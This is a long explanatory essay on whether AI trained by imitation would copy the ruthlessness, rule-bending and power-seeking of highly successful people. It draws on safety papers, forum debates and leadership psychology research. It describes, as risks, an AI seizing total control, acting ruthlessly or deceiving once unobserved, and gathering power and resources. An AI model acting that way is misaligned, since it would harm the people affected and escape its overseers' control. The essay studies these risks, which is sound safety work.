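# Power-seeking and rule-bending among highly successful people, and what an AI that imitates them would copy

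## Why imitating humans might make AI safe, and the reply from successful people

Imitation learning trains an AI system to predict and reproduce what people did or wrote in given situations. Developers first train the language models behind today's chatbots this way, on a vast amount of human text. Some researchers think the method has a safety advantage, because people generally do not try to take over the world, so a system that behaves like them should not try to either. One reply is that this depends on which people the system imitates. Developers want AI that can run a company or win a lawsuit, and according to this reply, the people who do such things well are more ambitious, more ruthless and more willing to bend rules than most. A system that copied their skills might also copy these traits.

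The reply treats three traits as one, though they can occur separately. Power-seeking means trying to gain or keep more control over people, resources or offices than the task requires. Rule-bending means breaking a law or norm, or using its gaps against its purpose, to get ahead. Ruthlessness means being willing to harm or deceive others whenever that serves one's goal. For example, a founder who opens for business before the licence arrives has bent a rule but may wish nobody harm. An office politician may wreck a colleague's career without breaking any rule.

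### How imitation learning works

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025), a textbook on controlling robots and virtual characters, describes two ways to give a learning system feedback. In reinforcement learning, a human expert gives the system positive rewards for good actions and negative rewards for bad ones, and the system adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. In imitation learning, the expert performs the task, and the system learns from the difference between what the expert did and what the system would have done. The demonstrator is the person whose recorded behavior or writing the system learns to imitate.

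The simplest method, behavior cloning, turns that gap into a number. The record consists of episodes, each a series of steps, and at every step the demonstrator faced some situation s and took some action a. The system is a rule π that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. In the notation of *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), training looks for the rule that maximizes

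Σᵢ Σₕ log πₕ(aₕⁱ | sₕⁱ)

where i counts episodes and h counts steps. In words, training puts as much probability as it can on what the demonstrator actually did in each situation.

For example, suppose the record holds 100 cases of a seller who knows of a flaw in the goods, and the seller keeps quiet in 20 of them. If the system can't distinguish the cases, training picks the probability p of keeping quiet that maximizes 20 log p + 80 log(1 − p), which is p = 0.2. The system will then keep quiet about as often as the sellers did. This objective doesn't take into account whether keeping quiet was wrong or whether the seller profited from it.

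*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), which language models learn to do in pretraining, is also behavior cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrators are all the people whose writing went into the training data. Developers then train the model further. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), all the leading language models are reinforcement-learning agents with a penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive base model. An argument about imitators therefore applies directly to the base model, but applies to the finished product only as far as the base model's habits survive.

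### Why a capable agent might want power

The safety case for imitation responds to a worry about capable agents in general. Money, computers, allies and continued operation help with nearly any goal, so an agent that plans well has a reason to pursue them whatever its final goal is. A system assigned to cure a disease would benefit from owning more laboratories, and one assigned to raise a company's share price would benefit from friendly regulators. Neither can finish if somebody switches it off. The best-known statement of this idea is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called it instrumental convergence.

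Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that defenders of the thesis move too quickly from the claim that power would be useful to an agent to the claim that the agent will pursue it. He could use the money from a bank robbery, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Scruples like these act as side constraints, which limit how a person pursues a goal even when breaking them would serve that goal. Thorstad admits that he sometimes bends his scruples, but he would not abandon them for a large gain. He thinks most people are like him: few pursue great power at serious expense to others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

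Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to examine the thesis and finds at least an element of truth in it. But the thesis may not predict much, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If that is right, what ordinary people do with ordinary opportunities is a poor guide to what someone near the top would do.

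### Cohen and Hutter's simple argument

If people have scruples like Thorstad's, a system that copies people might acquire them without anyone having to design them in. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) expressed the hope that an agent that imitates aligned human behavior well enough should also be aligned, meaning that it would act as its users intend. A 2019 forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, recording what they type in response to what they see, training a system on the record, and then running many fast copies. The people could be "happy humans who earnestly try to follow instructions". In the comments, a defender of the plan described humans as "weak, conservative, lazy, impact-sensitive" optimizers and saw the point of imitation as making a machine with the same qualities.

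The fullest statement comes from Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, open with what they call a simple argument. Its steps are these:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, to the point of leaving everyone else defenseless.
2. Very few humans who did gain such control would accept human extinction.
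3. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.
4. A system that took total control and then caused or allowed extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, on both counts, and easy to tell apart from one.

So an advanced imitation learner would very likely not do this. Cohen and Hutter also argue that training pushes the system hard toward being indistinguishable from a human, which is a safe target, so anyone who predicts disaster must explain carefully how that push would fail.

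The four steps are different kinds of claims. The one about total control is a historical fact. The one about extinction is a fairly safe guess about what people would do in a position nobody has held. The claim that the imitation will be good is a prediction about engineering. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, a forum post on the same side, concedes that a faithful imitator must generalize properly while it is still learning, and that this "really is hard". Cohen and Hutter (2022) provide some mathematical support in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which studies an imitator that can sometimes hand a decision back to the demonstrator. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, there is an upper limit on how likely it is with the imitator acting instead. This guarantee offers no protection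 against anything the demonstrator would have been likely to do.

The conclusion is also narrower than "existentially safe" might suggest. It concerns extinction caused by a system that has taken total control. A system could lie to its customers, bribe a regulator or seize a country while still imitating some person fairly well.

### Ability or will

On 30 April, Grilo (2024) posted the abstract, introduction and conclusion of an earlier version of the paper to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, in a link post with the same title, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Matthew Barnett replied that he agreed with the basic thesis but thought the argument for it was weak. He wrote that the obvious reason no human has controlled all of humanity is that no human has ever been able to. If people lacked the ability, their record is no evidence about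 whether they wanted to, and there is "zero data" on what a person would do with the power to dominate everyone else.

The objection depends on the difference between restraint and external constraint, which can look the same from outside. Restraint is passing up an available gain in power or advantage because of one's own values. An external constraint is a limit enforced by courts, voters, rivals or lack of means. A shopkeeper who does not conquer France is not evidence of restraint, because he lacks the means to do it. In 2019, commenters on *Just Imitate Humans?* raised a related doubt about whether humans, and so imitations of humans, would be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances.

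Vasco Grilo defended the paper the next day. In his view very few people want even the means to control humanity, because each further dollar adds less to a life than the last. Give a random person $10 million, and that person will have little desire to take risks for $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's resources by his reckoning. Index funds would do more for the family's happiness. A good imitator would share the disposition, stop acquiring things past a certain point and never come near control of humanity. (Grilo put $10 million at 0.01% of the world's resources. On his own total of $100 trillion it is a thousandth of that, which makes the leap he describes a factor of a million.)

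Barnett agreed that a good imitator would probably feel diminishing returns and so avoid very large risks. But he did not think this explained why people in the past had stopped short of total control. He argued that plenty of people want wealth and power, and that they stopped short because they had no workable way to get total control. When Grilo said that very few people would want $10 trillion without the broad consent of others, Barnett flatly disagreed. He thought that if people could really keep and spend the money, the share who would take it might be under half, but he would be surprised if it were under 10%.

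Neither man had data, and the 10% is an impression. Barnett's argument about history is still the stronger one, because nobody would have ruled the world whether people lacked the desire or only the ability. Leaders who had a real chance to keep power, and either took it or gave it up, are better evidence of what people want. Grilo also argued that people gain power gradually and that many imitators would hold one another in check, but as Barnett said, these points mostly describe external constraints. Barnett also expected imitators to be safe because they would lack godlike powers, but he distinguished this from being safe because of human-like motives. The two were close on extinction, which Barnett was "pretty confident" the vast majority of people would not want.

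Grilo's case also depends on the words "random human". Most people who came into $10 million might well retire on it. But the people who already have $10 million and work eighty-hour weeks to turn it into a billion are not a random sample, and their decisions fill the business press.

### Which humans

Two days into the exchange, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that imitation could easily be dangerous if the people imitated want mass death, giving religious terrorists and radical eco-activists as examples. Grilo replied that such groups will not train the most powerful models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the leading models imitate most humans. This is a decent answer about terrorists but a weaker one about executives and politicians, because their words and deeds are in the training data of every leading model and developers have commercial reasons to imitate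 them well.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who is otherwise very pessimistic, also relies on a premise about the people an AI imitates. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he gives two explanations that work in practice for how an AI could accomplish impressive things. One is consequentialism, by which he means that the system has certain outcomes as goals and searches for actions that bring them about. He thinks this makes a system ruthless by default. The other is imitation. He claims that today's language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation in pretraining, and that such systems are not ruthless by default because "the thing they’re imitating is non-ruthless humans".

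Byrnes treats this as obvious, and for the kind of person he has in mind it nearly is. Few people fit his description of a ruthless sociopath, who lies, cheats and steals whenever it is selfishly beneficial and does not care whether anyone lives or dies. But in the same passage he describes imitation as training an AI to predict what a *skilled* human would do. His safety premise is about people in general, while his account of capability is about skilled people. The difference is harmless if skilled people are about as scrupulous as everyone else. But if the skilled people whom developers most want to copy are less scrupulous, Byrnes is basing his reassurance on a different group from the one the AI would imitate.

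A reader made much the same complaint under the post, writing that there is at best a vague tendency for smarter people to be nicer, that most of history looks full of ruthlessness, and that most people, if asked, would sooner agree that smarter humans are *more* ruthless. The same thread includes the observation that sociopaths seem to hold more than their share of power, and the hope that most powerful people would still be minimally decent. Scott Sumner takes the opposite view. He sees agents becoming more ethical as they become more intelligent, and is cautiously hopeful that AI will continue the trend. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* responds that his argument is not very reassuring. None of these writers offers measurements, and intelligence is different from success, since a brilliant archivist may never gain power while a relentless party boss of middling intelligence may.

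*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues more broadly that we should expect AI trained on human text to absorb malicious behavior and the full range of human goals, including self-preservation and power-seeking, along with language and reasoning. Depending on the text it is given, such a model can imitate many kinds of people, some of them not benevolent. The paper's greatest concern is an imitator with more reach than the people it imitates, since a system that acts at great speed over the internet can pursue an ordinary human motive in ways no ordinary human could. The reply from successful people is stronger because it focuses on them, while the paper discusses humans in general.

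### The reply and its four links

The strongest version of the reply starts from the claim that nobody would pay much for an imitation of the average person. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* observes that demonstrations have to come from experts at the task, and that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise finds no reason to believe that a pure imitator would generalize beyond the capability of the people it copies. A developer who wants a first-rate negotiator or chief executive therefore needs the records of first-rate negotiators and chief executives. Those people won contests for promotion, money or votes, which screened out much of the laziness and caution that made humans seem safe to imitate. The remaining restraints on them are largely external, such as boards, courts, rivals and the next election.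 An imitator trained on their conduct has learned how they act when others are watching and able to punish them. If it is put in a position where nobody can, the best guess is that it will do whatever they would do there.

This version of the reply disputes the idea that humans lack the will to take control, but not the extinction premise. Tycoons and dictators want customers and subjects, and Grilo is surely right that people who want praise need others alive to give it. Cohen and Hutter also rely on a contrast, drawn in the conclusion of the text Grilo posted, between imitators and long-term planners that developers train to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". The reply weakens this contrast, because choosing demonstrators for their results brings back some of the pressure for competence, even though the AI still imitates a human.

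The reply depends on four claims, each of which could be false while the others are true:

1. Ruthless people hold more than their share of the positions at the top.
2. The record of human behavior gives people at the top more than their share of space.
3. A system that imitates competent people picks up their character along with their competence.
4. Nothing later in the system's development removes what it picked up.

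The claim about highly successful people falls within psychology and the study of organizations. Much of the research uses the dark triad of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. People have these traits to varying degrees, so a high score does not make someone a sociopath, the term in Byrnes's title.

The claim about the record concerns who gets written about and survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from those who came through a selection while overlooking those who failed. If ruthless gamblers who won have biographies and those who went bankrupt do not, the record will make ruthlessness look more profitable than it is. Developers may add their own success filter, which is any step that keeps the behavior of successful people in the training data and drops or down-weights the rest. The reply could still hold without this claim, because a user can select for successful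 people by asking a language model to answer like a celebrated chief executive, however little of the training data came from such people.

The formula above only partly answers whether an AI that learns competence from people also learns their character. Training rewards accurate prediction of what the demonstrator did, so if the demonstrator made a clever opening offer and then lied to close the deal, both are in the training data. That does not mean a system must lie whenever it makes such an offer. Developers also work extensively on changing a model's behavior after pretraining, which could remove ruthless habits or add to them. Byrnes expects reward-driven training, at full power, to produce ruthlessness whatever the demonstrators were like.

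Even if ruthless people are over-represented both at the top and in the record, the effect may be modest. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 2% of people in general and 8% of those at the top are ruthless, and the top supplies half of the record. Ruthless people then supply 5% of the record (half of 8% plus half of 2%). That is two and a half times their share of the population, but everyone else still supplies 95%. An AI that chose its behavior at random from this record would be ruthless one time in twenty. That rate would be alarming in a system that handles millions of decisions, but the system would still be far less ruthless than one modeled only on a ruthless elite.

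### Success that requires ruthlessness, and success that merely comes with it

In the invented figures, most people at the top are not ruthless. Some people who make the reply would deny this. On the strong version of the reply, success at the highest level requires ruthlessness. Nearly everyone who gets there is ruthless, and anyone who seems not to be is either hiding it or has not really reached the top, so P(ruthless | top) is close to 1. On the weak version, ruthlessness and success occur together more often than they would by chance, so P(ruthless | top) is greater than P(ruthless). The 8% against 2% above is enough to satisfy the weak version.

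A developer would have to respond very differently to the weak and strong versions. If only the weak version holds, some people reached the top without ruthlessness, and a developer can choose them as demonstrators, though the dataset would be smaller and they would take work to identify. The trait might even be useless. If selection committees mistake arrogance for ability, for example, a system without the arrogance would perform just as well. If the strong version holds, no suitable demonstrators exist, and removing any ruthlessness from the data also removes the best performance. A developer under competitive pressure would then be tempted to leave it in.

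The answer may vary by career. Intimidation may be the quickest way for a party boss to win a majority, but it can't make a mathematician's false proof correct. The strong version could therefore be true of some careers and clearly false of others, in which case an imitator's character would depend on the job its makers had in mind.

The two versions also need different evidence. The strong version would be false for a competitive field if a fair number of people reached the top and kept their scruples even when that put them at a disadvantage, but the weak version could still be true. Testing the weak version requires comparing rates of unscrupulous behavior between people at the top and everyone else. Ideally, researchers would have measured the people at the top both before and after they rose, because high office may change those who hold it.

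## Whether ruthless people rise to the top, and what rank does to them

If the weak version of the reply is right, ruthless people are more common at the top than elsewhere. Nobody has a good count, partly because few chief executives will take a personality test for researchers. Psychologists have mostly studied the easier question of whether people who score high on the dark triad, or who are simply unpleasant, are more likely than others to end up in charge. Other researchers have run experiments to test whether being in charge makes people behave worse.

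### How psychologists measure the dark triad

The psychologists Paulhus and Williams coined the term "dark triad" in 2002, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behaviors*. It covers Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Machiavellian people tend to think that others are malicious or incompetent, and they use deceit and exploitation to get what they want. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and feel entitled to admiration. Psychopathy at work has three parts, which Iowa State University (2018) lists as boldness (dominance over others), disinhibition (impulsiveness) and meanness (lack of empathy). Of these, only meanness comes close to ruthlessness. A bold but kind person would also gain points on a psychopathy scale, so a high total does not always indicate a readiness to harm people.

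Most studies rely on questionnaires that people fill in about themselves. The most widely used narcissism test offers pairs of statements, such as liking to be the center of attention or preferring to blend in with the crowd, and counts how often a person picks the narcissistic one. Dolan (2025), in *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders*, quotes the researcher Alexander Marbut as saying that schemers "openly admit" to their tactics and to rejecting conventional ethics, though one might expect them to lie on a test like this.

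Researchers have had to measure narcissism in chief executives indirectly. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) describes studies that inferred it from the prominence of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, or from the ratio of their cash pay to that of the next-best-paid executive. These measures are ingenious, but a high pay ratio could also reflect skilled negotiation or a generous board. The paper adds that the same researchers often devise both the narcissism measure and the performance measure, which makes it easier to find the expected result by accident.

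The results are usually correlations, written r, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two quantities have no straight-line relationship. *When Do Effect Sizes Actually Capture Effects?* (Amari, 2023) describes benchmarks that Gignac and Szodorai drew from more than 700 pooled correlations in research on individual differences. They suggest calling 0.10 small, 0.20 moderate and 0.30 large. Fewer than 3% of the correlations they collected reached 0.50.

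Researchers also distinguish leadership emergence, which is whether others see someone as a leader or let that person take the role, from leadership effectiveness, which is how well the person then does the job. Emergence determines how many ruthless people are among the leaders an AI might imitate. Effectiveness bears on what a developer would lose by leaving those people out.

### Who gets to lead

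*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, found a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader across 92 independent samples. Headlines have made a stronger claim, that one in five chief executives is a psychopath. Credé told Iowa State University that people with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to lead, but that nothing suggested psychopaths fill every executive suite.

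The average combines different results for men and women. Men with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, and others rated them as slightly more effective. Women with these tendencies were about as likely as other women to become leaders, but others rated them as less effective. Harms said that men "are getting away with it." Where most people at the top are men, the result for men is the relevant one, though that link is also weak.

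The findings also depend on how researchers define leadership emergence. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* cites a meta-analysis in which psychopathy was related to the number of leadership positions people had held but not to peers' ratings of them as informal leaders. This may mean that such people are better at getting appointed than at winning over their colleagues.

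The evidence on narcissism comes with more usable numbers. Grijalva and colleagues pooled 18 samples with 3,131 people and found a correlation of 0.12 between narcissism and leadership emergence. Tests and ratings contain random error, which makes a correlation look smaller than the real one, so they corrected for it with the standard formula

ρ = r / √(reliability of the test × reliability of the rating)

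A perfectly consistent measure has a reliability of 1. Correcting the correlation of 0.12 for typical reliabilities of 0.87 for the narcissism test and 0.61 for peer ratings raises it to about 0.16, which matches the pooled corrected figure.

Most of these 18 samples were undergraduates, often strangers who discussed a problem in a group with no appointed leader and then rated one another, so the ratings often reflected first impressions. The corrected correlation was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known them longer, although the margins of error overlap. An older experiment by Paulhus, which Grijalva and colleagues describe, suggests why the correlation might fall as people get to know each other. Group members described narcissists as confident and entertaining after one meeting, but as hostile, arrogant and cold after several weeks of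 meetings.

Grijalva and colleagues then tested whether extraversion explains why narcissists emerge as leaders. Narcissists tend to be extraverted (corrected correlation 0.55), and extraverts tend to emerge as leaders (0.33). When they put both traits into one regression, the coefficient for narcissism fell from 0.16 to −0.03. So a narcissist is no more likely to emerge as a leader than an equally extraverted person who isn't a narcissist.

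This weakens the strong version of the reply, because it suggests that groups reward energy and assertiveness, which plenty of decent people also have. It affects the weak version less, because extraversion and narcissism are correlated, so groups that pick extraverts will still pick more than their share of narcissists. A developer who copied the winners without looking further would also copy their narcissism, even though it hadn't helped them win.

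Machiavellianism has no clear link to becoming a leader. Dolan reports on a 2025 meta-analysis by Marbut, Harms and Credé, covering 163 samples and 510,925 people, which found inconsistent results on whether Machiavellians attain leadership positions, with no reliable advantage or penalty. *Predicting Leader Emergence with Bright and Dark Traits* found that leaders were less Machiavellian and more agreeable than other people. Once the analysis accounted for the overlap among nine traits, only extraversion, openness and dominance predicted who led.

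### How well they do the job

There is little evidence that dark traits make people better leaders, or that a developer would lose performance by excluding ruthless people from the demonstrations an AI imitates. Landay and colleagues found that psychopathic tendencies had a weak negative correlation with leader effectiveness and a moderate negative one with transformational leadership, the style in which a leader inspires followers and helps them develop. For narcissism, the corrected correlation with effectiveness was close to zero, at 0.03. More narcissistic leaders tended to rate themselves as more effective, with a correlation of 0.29, but the correlation was only 0.04 when their supervisors did the rating.

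A little of these traits may help, though. In six samples of working adults (1,713 people), Grijalva and colleagues found that supervisors gave the best ratings to leaders with middling narcissism. This curved relationship was slight, with a coefficient of −0.06, and was statistically significant in only two of the six samples when each was taken alone. Landay and Harms, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, suggest that psychopathic tendencies may also have an optimal level. They think boldness may help a leader make hard decisions when other people are afraid. If so, this helpful trait is also one that a person can have without being cruel.

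The harm falls mostly on subordinates. In the Machiavellianism meta-analysis, the trait explained nearly half of the variation in how followers rated their relationship with the leader, and more than a quarter of the variation in abusive supervision. A quarter of the variation corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, so these are very large effects for this kind of research. Yet supervisors and peers rated Machiavellian leaders about as effective as other leaders. Marbut thinks that bosses and colleagues often don't know how vicious the worst cases are. This should worry a developer who picks demonstrators by their performance reviews, because the reviewers may not see how those people treat their subordinates.

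An earlier meta-analysis found that psychopathy had only weak effects at work. More recently, Roth and Klehe (2025), in *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, pooled 166 samples with 49,350 people and concluded that psychopathy substantially reduces performance of core tasks and voluntary help to colleagues. They also concluded that it increases harmful conduct such as sabotage and bullying. The effects came mostly from secondary psychopathy, which Hedrih (2026), in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, describes as impulsive, hostile and easily stressed. Primary psychopathy, the cold and calculating form, did less damage.

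That difference matters because competition for promotion probably removes many of the impulsive people. Those who remain would disproportionately be calculating people, who are better at choosing when to harm someone. Roth and Klehe also found that the effects varied with people's level in the hierarchy. A review summarized by the British Psychological Society found something similar in older data, where psychopathy had even weaker effects on work outcomes among people in authority. But PsyPost's *Teams led by powerful but psychopathic leaders perform worse study finds* reports that among German middle managers, a leader's meanness was associated with worse team performance when the leader had a lot of power. It is still unclear whether high rank hides the damage or increases it.

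### Two studies that followed people for 14 years

Most of the studies behind these averages measured personality and leadership at about the same time. *People with disagreeable personalities ... do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) used a better design. It followed up people whose personalities researchers had measured at university, before their careers began, to find out how much power each had about 14 years later.

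They studied disagreeableness, a tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. It belongs to the "big five," the standard set of broad personality traits, not to the dark triad. But disagreeable people tend to deceive and manipulate others for gain and to ignore other people's welfare, so the trait resembles mild ruthlessness.

The first study had 457 participants, all former undergraduates or business students at three American universities. They had taken the personality test between 1999 and 2008, and in 2018 they reported their influence over decisions, their control over subordinates and their rank. Anderson and colleagues combined the three into one power score. In the second study, with 214 different people, they also asked two to four coworkers of each participant to rate that person's power and behavior. The researchers had publicly registered their analysis plan before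 looking at the results.

The table gives the standardized coefficients (β) from each study's basic model. A β of 0.25 means that people one standard deviation higher on the trait scored, on average, a quarter of a standard deviation higher on power.

| Trait at university | First study (457 people) | Second study (214 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraversion | 0.25 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.34) | 0.24 (0.11 to 0.37) |
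| Disagreeableness | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.15) |

Disagreeable people rose about as far as other people. Anderson and colleagues looked hard for exceptions but found the same result for men and women, white and nonwhite participants, large and small organizations, and people who changed jobs often or seldom. It held even in workplaces that participants described as harsh, selfish and suspicious, where one would expect a bully to do well. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than those at either extreme.

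The coworkers' ratings in the second study suggest an explanation. Four kinds of behavior went with having more power:

| Behavior at work | Correlation with power | Correlation with disagreeableness at university |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intimidating and dominating others | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Building alliances with influential people | 0.49 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Helping and caring about others | 0.36 | −0.23 |
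| Being good at the job | 0.45 | −0.11 (not significant) |

Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with more power, but they were also less generous, which was associated with less. In a model that separated these two paths, the path through intimidation was +0.11 and the path through lower generosity was −0.16. They nearly cancel, which is why the overall figure is close to zero. Extraverts did more of all four behaviors measured.

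On these numbers, a person who could intimidate rivals and still do favors for everyone else would get the gain without the loss. That is roughly the popular picture of a successful politician, and such a person would not show up in an average over all disagreeable people. The explanation is also less secure than the main result. Personality was measured 14 years before power, but coworkers rated behavior and power in the same survey, so some people may have started to intimidate others only after they gained rank.

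The studies provide less evidence about people at the very top. The participants averaged about 38 years old, an age at which few people run large companies. The top 1% of the first sample would be four or five people. The studies measured rank as a fraction of the levels in a person's own organization, so the head of a small firm could outrank a vice president at a multinational, though people in larger organizations did report slightly less power. The first study also excluded the self-employed and anyone in an organization with fewer than five employees, which would rule out many founders in their early years.

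Everybody in both samples had also attended a selective university, and Anderson and colleagues wonder whether this made their studies underestimate the importance of competence. They leave open whether disagreeableness helps people keep power. That may be the more important question about heads of government, who often have to defeat challengers for years.

### What a small correlation does at the top

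Even a correlation as weak as 0.1 can have a larger effect at the far end of the distribution than in the middle, and the far end is where a developer would look for outstanding people to imitate. Plant and animal breeders have a formula for this effect.

Put the trait and success on standard scales, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the relationship is a straight line, people with a success score of S have an average trait score of rS. Now select everyone above some cutoff t. The average trait score in the selected group is then

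r × i, where i = φ(t) / p

Here p is the fraction of people selected, φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff t, and i, the selection intensity, is the average success score of the people selected. For the top 1%, t is 2.33 and i is 2.67. With r = 0.1, the selected group averages 0.27 standard deviations above everyone else on the trait.

A difference of 0.27 standard deviations is too small to notice in any one person. It makes more difference to how many extreme scorers the group contains. Call people "very high" on a trait if they score in the top 2% of the general population. If both trait and success follow a bell curve, very high scorers make up the following shares of the group at the top:

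| Correlation with success | Average shift, top 1% | Very high scorers, top 1% | Average shift, top 1 in 10,000 | Very high scorers, top 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.7% | 0.20 | 3.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 3.6% | 0.40 | 4.8% |
| 0.12 | 0.32 | 4.0% | 0.48 | 5.6% |
| 0.16 | 0.43 | 5.0% | 0.63 | 7.5% |

The first two rows of the table give a reasonable range for psychopathy, since Landay and colleagues found a weak link and 0.10 is the benchmark for a small correlation. Very psychopathic people would then be 1.4 to 2.4 times as common at the top as in the population, depending on how exclusive the top is. The last two rows use Grijalva and colleagues' figures for narcissism, before and after correcting for measurement error. Even at the highest figure in the table, more than 92% of the people at the top are outside the very high range.

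The same arithmetic can show how strong a correlation would be needed to produce a given share of ruthless people at the top. In the invented example, 2% of people in general are ruthless, compared with 8% at the top. If the top means the best 1%, this requires a correlation of about 0.26, which is higher than for any dark trait here. If it means the best 1 in 10,000, the correlation needs to be only about 0.17, close to the corrected figure for narcissism. Headlines about psychopathic chief executives suggest that one in five people at the top are very high scorers. For that to be true of the top 1%, the correlation would have to be about 0.5, and hardly any correlations in personality research are that strong.

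The null result in Anderson and colleagues' first study rules out disagreeableness being a major advantage, but very disagreeable people could still be twice as common at the top. If we treat the coefficients as correlations, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14. Very disagreeable people, who are 2% of the population, could then make up anywhere from 1.5% to 4.5% of the top 1%.

Careers also consist of many contests, but the formula treats them as one. Suppose people reach the top 1% through five rounds of promotion. About 40% pass each round, luck is independent between rounds, and the trait has a correlation of 0.1 with success in each. The shift is then about 0.48 standard deviations instead of 0.27. This matters more for narcissism than for disagreeableness. Grijalva and colleagues' figures for narcissism come mostly from single contests, often one group discussion, so the effect could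 add up over a career. It could also fade if colleagues tire of narcissists as quickly as Paulhus's students did. Anderson and colleagues measured power after 14 years, so their figures for disagreeableness already include any effect that had accumulated by then.

The weakest assumption is that the relationship between ruthlessness and rank is linear. Nobody has measured whether a correlation found among students and middle managers still holds for heads of state. The curved relationships in the meta-analyses may mean that people with extreme scores drop out before they reach the top. If so, the top would contain many somewhat ruthless people and few extremely ruthless ones. But coldness may help more in a fight for control of a company or a country than in an ordinary office.

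### Whether rank itself changes conduct

All of this assumes that people at the top had the same character before they got there. Anderson and colleagues raise the possibility that a nasty chief executive became nasty after getting the job. A correlation measured at one moment doesn't show whether the nastiness or the job came first. Amari lists this problem as simultaneity, meaning that each of two things may be causing the other.

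Anderson and colleagues' data give little support to the idea that gaining power makes people more callous, at least in mid-career. They also measured personality in 2018, at the same time as power, and again found no link between power and disagreeableness. If power had made people more callous, the powerful participants should have been more disagreeable by then. But participants rated their own personalities in a questionnaire, and people may not notice that they have changed.

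The best-known evidence that high standing corrupts people comes from research on social class. In 2012, Paul Piff and colleagues published seven studies in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*. In two of them, observers at road junctions found that drivers of more expensive cars were more likely to cut off other vehicles and to drive past pedestrians waiting to cross. In the laboratory, people of higher class were more likely to lie in a negotiation and to cheat in a game of chance to win a prize.

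One of the seven studies comes closest to testing rank itself. Piff and colleagues asked some participants to compare themselves with people at the very bottom of society, which made them feel relatively privileged. They then offered everyone sweets from a jar and said the rest would go to children in a nearby laboratory. The participants who felt privileged took more. Because the researchers assigned the comparison at random, a difference in upbringing could not explain this result.

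The work has not held up well. The psychologist Gregory Francis pointed out in the same year that it was unlikely that all seven studies would find the effect with samples of that size, even if it was real, and he suspected that unsuccessful results had gone unpublished. Later teams that repeated individual studies have mostly failed to find the effect. An expensive car is also a poor measure of power, and the type of person who buys one may drive badly for reasons other than power.

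James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop deliberately misdelivered letters to rich and poor households in a Dutch city to see who would send them on. The households did not know they were in a study, and some of the envelopes visibly contained money. The rich households returned substantially more of the letters. In an early version of the paper, the economists reported no difference in how much the two groups cared about others, once they allowed for the pressures of poverty and for how much more a banknote is worth to a poor family.

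Neither line of research deals with power in the sense that matters for the reply. A rich family with someone else's letter, for example, has no authority over anyone. Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder, François Pralong and John Antonakis came closer in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). They made some participants leaders in a game for real money and let them decide how much they and their followers would be paid. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing an option that shrank the group's total. The researchers varied the number of followers each leader had and the number of such options available.

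In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders who had more followers or more freedom of choice took the corrupt options more often. The second, with 240 people, followed leaders over repeated rounds. Those who had scored as more honest beforehand were less corrupt at the start, but their honesty did not prevent corruption as time went on. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and naturally high testosterone, so individual differences still mattered to some extent.

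This is the best evidence here that position changes conduct, because the experimenters assigned the power themselves and the leaders could take real money from others. But it was a laboratory game with small sums, the followers were strangers, and nobody had a reputation to protect or a company to look after. Having more followers may also have raised the reward for taking the money, so the leaders might have been responding only to the larger reward. Real power also brings larger rewards, so it could still change how people behave even if that explanation is right.

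### Why the cause matters to an imitator

The first possibility is that ruthless people at the top have been ruthless all their lives, and that slightly more such people reach the top than chance would predict. Their ruthlessness should then show up early, in how they treated classmates and junior colleagues, which would help a developer exclude them from the people an AI imitates. The evidence above suggests that excluding them would reduce the AI's performance only slightly.

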